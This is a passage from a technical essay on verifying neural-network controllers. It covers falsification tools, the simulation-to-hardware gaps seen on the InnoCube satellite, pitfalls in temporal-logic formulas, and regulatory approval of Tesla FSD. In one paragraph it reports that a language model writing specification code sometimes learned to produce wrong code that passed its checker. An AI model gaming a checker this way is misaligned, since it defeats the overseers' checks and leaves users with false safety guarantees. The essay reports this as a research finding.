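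Learned controllers make each run slower, because a large network takes longer to compute an action than a simple formula does. Shi and colleagues therefore replace the network during the search with a short program that imitates it, much like the programs Zhu and colleagues extracted. They also change how the search handles requirements joined by "and". In one test case, a car must keep its heading within 90 degrees and stay within 2 metres of the centre of the road. The score for both requirements together is the smaller of their two scores, so an ordinary search keeps trying to violate whichever is easier to break and may never test the other. Their tool, Synthify, tries to violate one requirement at a time, usually choosing the most promising one and sometimes choosing at random.

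On eight systems with learned controllers, Synthify's success rate was on average 83.5 per cent higher than that of PSY-TaLiRo, an older, established tool, for the same number of attempts. It also found a single violation 12.8 times as fast. Some of PSY-TaLiRo's attempts therefore failed on systems that do have violations, which is a reason for caution when a search finds none.

Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, go further and learn a model of the whole system from recorded runs. They calculate an input that should make the model violate the formula, then try it on the real system. If the real system satisfies the formula, the violation came from an error in the model, and they add the new run to the training data. On benchmarks from the 2024 verification competition, this method needed orders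 of magnitude fewer runs of the real system than searches that don't model its behaviour.

A failed search is hard to interpret. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, ran the tool S-TaLiRo on three systems, each with a traditional controller and one trained by reinforcement learning. It found violations of seven out of eight requirements with the traditional controllers and of five with the learned ones. (A table in the paper gives eight and six.) For a steam condenser, whose pressure must stay within a narrow band for five seconds, the results were as follows:

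| Controller | Searches that found a violation | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 30 of 30 | 0.2 s |
| Learned, best of four training methods | 24 of 30 | 85.6 s |
| Learned, worst of four training methods | 29 of 30 | 70.2 s |

Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that learned controllers are harder to verify. They may be right, but the numbers could also mean that the learned controllers violate the requirement less often. If a search needs only 0.2 seconds to find a violation by the traditional controller, that controller probably violates the requirement for almost any input. Finding fewer violations can mean a better controller or a worse search, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

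For the same reason, falsification can show that a controller violates its specification but can never prove that it satisfies it. A search that finds no violation doesn't even give the $3/n$ bound, because the search program selects its inputs instead of drawing them at random from real use.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers every state in its model, including the rare ones. It doesn't cover anything that the model gets wrong.

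A plant model can omit effects that occur in the real hardware, as InnoCube's simulator did with two effects in the satellite's reaction wheels. Each wheel can fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after the operators switch it on. At low speeds, a wheel sometimes stops responding for several seconds and then jumps. Djebko and colleagues ran the same seven manoeuvres in flight and in simulation. The table shows how many seconds passed before the satellite stayed within 1 degree of its target.

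| Manoeuvre | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 14 | 38 | 38 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 36 |
| Orbit | 44 | 92 | 66 | 44 | 96 | 74 | 44 |

The network worked well with wheels it had never trained on. But if the specification had required settling within 60 seconds, all seven simulated manoeuvres would have satisfied it and four of the seven real ones would have violated it. A correct proof based on the simulator's equations could therefore have given the wrong answer about the satellite. Tests in the simulator would have had the same fault, so this is a reason to test the hardware, not to prefer simulated tests to proofs.

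*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in a project on grasping space debris with a robotic arm. The engineers wrote 20 requirements and checked them with several formal tools. Some requirements looked satisfied in simulation, but the physical testbed then exposed hardware limitations.

Sensors cause a different problem, because a proof usually assumes that the controller acts on the true state $x$, while a real controller acts on a measurement $x+e$. If the error $e$ has a known limit, the verifier can treat it as one more disturbance. InnoCube has no star tracker, and in these experiments it worked out its orientation by adding up the rotation rates from a gyroscope. Djebko and colleagues estimated that one axis of the raw gyroscope signal was off by 0.76 degrees per second. Without the correction they applied, the estimated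 orientation would have been 46 degrees out after a minute, while the telemetry could still have shown the satellite exactly on target. An error that accumulates like this has no fixed limit, and nobody knows how to state a limit for the error of a camera in a city street.

The formula may also fail to say what its author meant. The school bus rule looks simple to write down. If the car has stopped and the bus is signalling, the car must stay stopped until the signal ends:

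$$\mathsf{G}\bigl((\textit{stopped}\wedge\textit{signal})\rightarrow(\textit{stopped}\;\mathsf{U}\;\neg\textit{signal})\bigr).$$

In LTL, "until" requires the signal to end at some point. If the bus breaks down with its lights flashing, the car violates the formula even if it waits forever. The usual remedy is a weaker "until" that also allows the signal to never end, though the car may then block the road indefinitely. A worse problem arises if $\textit{signal}$ stands for what the car's cameras detect, because a car that never detects the bus then satisfies the formula.

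Finally, the controller on board may differ from the one in the proof. For InnoCube's first flight, the operators capped the change in wheel speed at 50 revolutions per minute each second, whereas in training the network could use up to 336. They also capped wheel speeds at 1,000 revolutions per minute on two axes and 500 on the third, compared with about 16,400 in training. These limits made the flight safer, but a proof about the network as trained would not have covered the network operating under them. The satellite also runs the network in code written for its small processor, and operators can load a new file of weights by radio. The proof therefore has to cover that code and that file, or someone has to show that they produce the same actions as the verified version.

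### Formulas written by language models

Few robot operators can write temporal logic, so researchers have tried letting language models do it. In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*, Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to turn plain-language descriptions of reach-avoid tasks into input for a program that computes a controller on a grid. They described 20 environments and paraphrased each description three times, for 60 test statements. One copy of the model writes the code, and a second copy compares it with the description and reports any mismatch.

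In one example from the second copy's instructions, the robot moves in an area 8 units wide and 5 units deep, but the code gives the depth as 8. The controller could then plan a route through the 3 units beyond the boundary, and the guarantee would apply to the 8-by-8 area in the code instead of the robot's actual area.

Bayat and colleagues found that their system handles varied wording and is more robust than asking the language model to plan the route itself. They allow only two rounds of correction. In longer exchanges, the model that wrote the code sometimes learned to produce wrong code that looked valid enough to pass the checker. This is a familiar risk when one fallible program trains against another. In NNSynth, by contrast, an exact calculation checks the network's proposals.

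GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones surely make fewer copying mistakes, but the tasks were easy in one respect because every obstacle came with coordinates. An instruction such as "don't crowd the patients" has no coordinates and no exact meaning, so no checker can prove that a formula matches it. The operator still has to look at some trajectories that the formula accepts and some that it rejects, and decide whether it sorted them correctly.

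### The gap in scale

The plant is a bigger obstacle to verifying InnoCube's controller than the network, which is small enough for current verification tools. The network has 39 inputs, three hidden layers of 64 neurons and about 11,000 weights. The attitude-control benchmark in the verification competition has hidden layers of the same size, and Akinwande and colleagues verified larger networks for that problem. But the benchmark covers only starting values within a range of 0.01 and lasts 3 seconds. The satellite may start in any orientation, it needed up to 96 seconds in the flights described above, and its wheels sometimes fail to respond to commands.

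For robots that work from cameras, the network is also an obstacle to proof. Current vision-language-action models have billions of parameters, and one with 7 billion is more than 600,000 times as large as InnoCube's network. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, while the pictures in the verified taxiing system described earlier contained 128. Xiong and Jagannathan's proofs for 896 state variables don't show that such large networks can be verified, because they cover the shield and not the network behind it.

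Manganaris and colleagues say that a network's design, as well as its size, limits verification. Many tools handle only networks of modest depth in which each neuron is either off or linear. The best robot policies now use diffusion models or transformers, the design behind language models, and work on verifying such policies has only begun. Manganaris and colleagues expect progress to come from accepting weaker guarantees. For long tasks in uncertain surroundings, they consider probabilistic guarantees over short periods the most feasible option.

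Samari and colleagues are more concerned with the plant. Accurate models of it are often unavailable, and existing models tend to be either incomplete or too complex to be useful. Engineers can instead derive a guarantee directly from recorded behaviour, but the guarantee must also hold for behaviour that nobody recorded. Farrell and colleagues call the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved, and add that it is also a social challenge to produce evidence that will convince certifiers and the public. In one of their case studies, an underwater vehicle that follows pipes, engineers verified the networks that interpret the sonar and some aspects of the closed loop, and also relied on simulation and run-time monitoring.

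AI systems that write proofs could reduce the work of verifying learned controllers. A proof checker tests every step mechanically, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. AI should help most with work that people now do by hand, such as deriving a braking condition like Prebet and colleagues' or proving that onboard code computes the same function as the verified network. The benefit is less certain where most of the effort is computation, as with the certificate that Vertovec and colleagues had to split into three million regions, although an AI might find a certificate that is easier to check. It is not yet known how much effort AI will save overall, and it won't supply a missing plant model or a limit on camera error.

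### What road authorities ask for

The Dutch approval of Tesla's FSD Supervised shows what one authority currently accepts as evidence. The approval falls under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance systems, and involved more than 400 requirements, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026). heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* adds that RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, relied on Article 39 of the European approval rules, which lets a member state approve technology that harmonised rules don't yet cover.

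RDW says it checked whether Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate. Its data experts also reviewed the company's statistical analysis, which compared cars that had the system with recent Teslas that didn't. RDW's own tests took more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads. Since the approval, Tesla has had to report every month instead of once a year, and RDW can investigate further or impose measures on the company. RDW concludes that the system is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems because the car monitors the driver continuously and strictly. It doesn't mention a mathematical proof about the network.

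The monthly reports address one weakness of testing, since they can reveal that conditions or software have changed. The driver addresses another, because a person may recognise a flooded road that the network has never seen. Neither the reports nor the driver gives a bound on what the network would do alone. A driverless taxi has no one at the wheel. The two Waymo recalls show how American regulation works once a defect is found. The company reports it to NHTSA and then has to correct it in every affected car.
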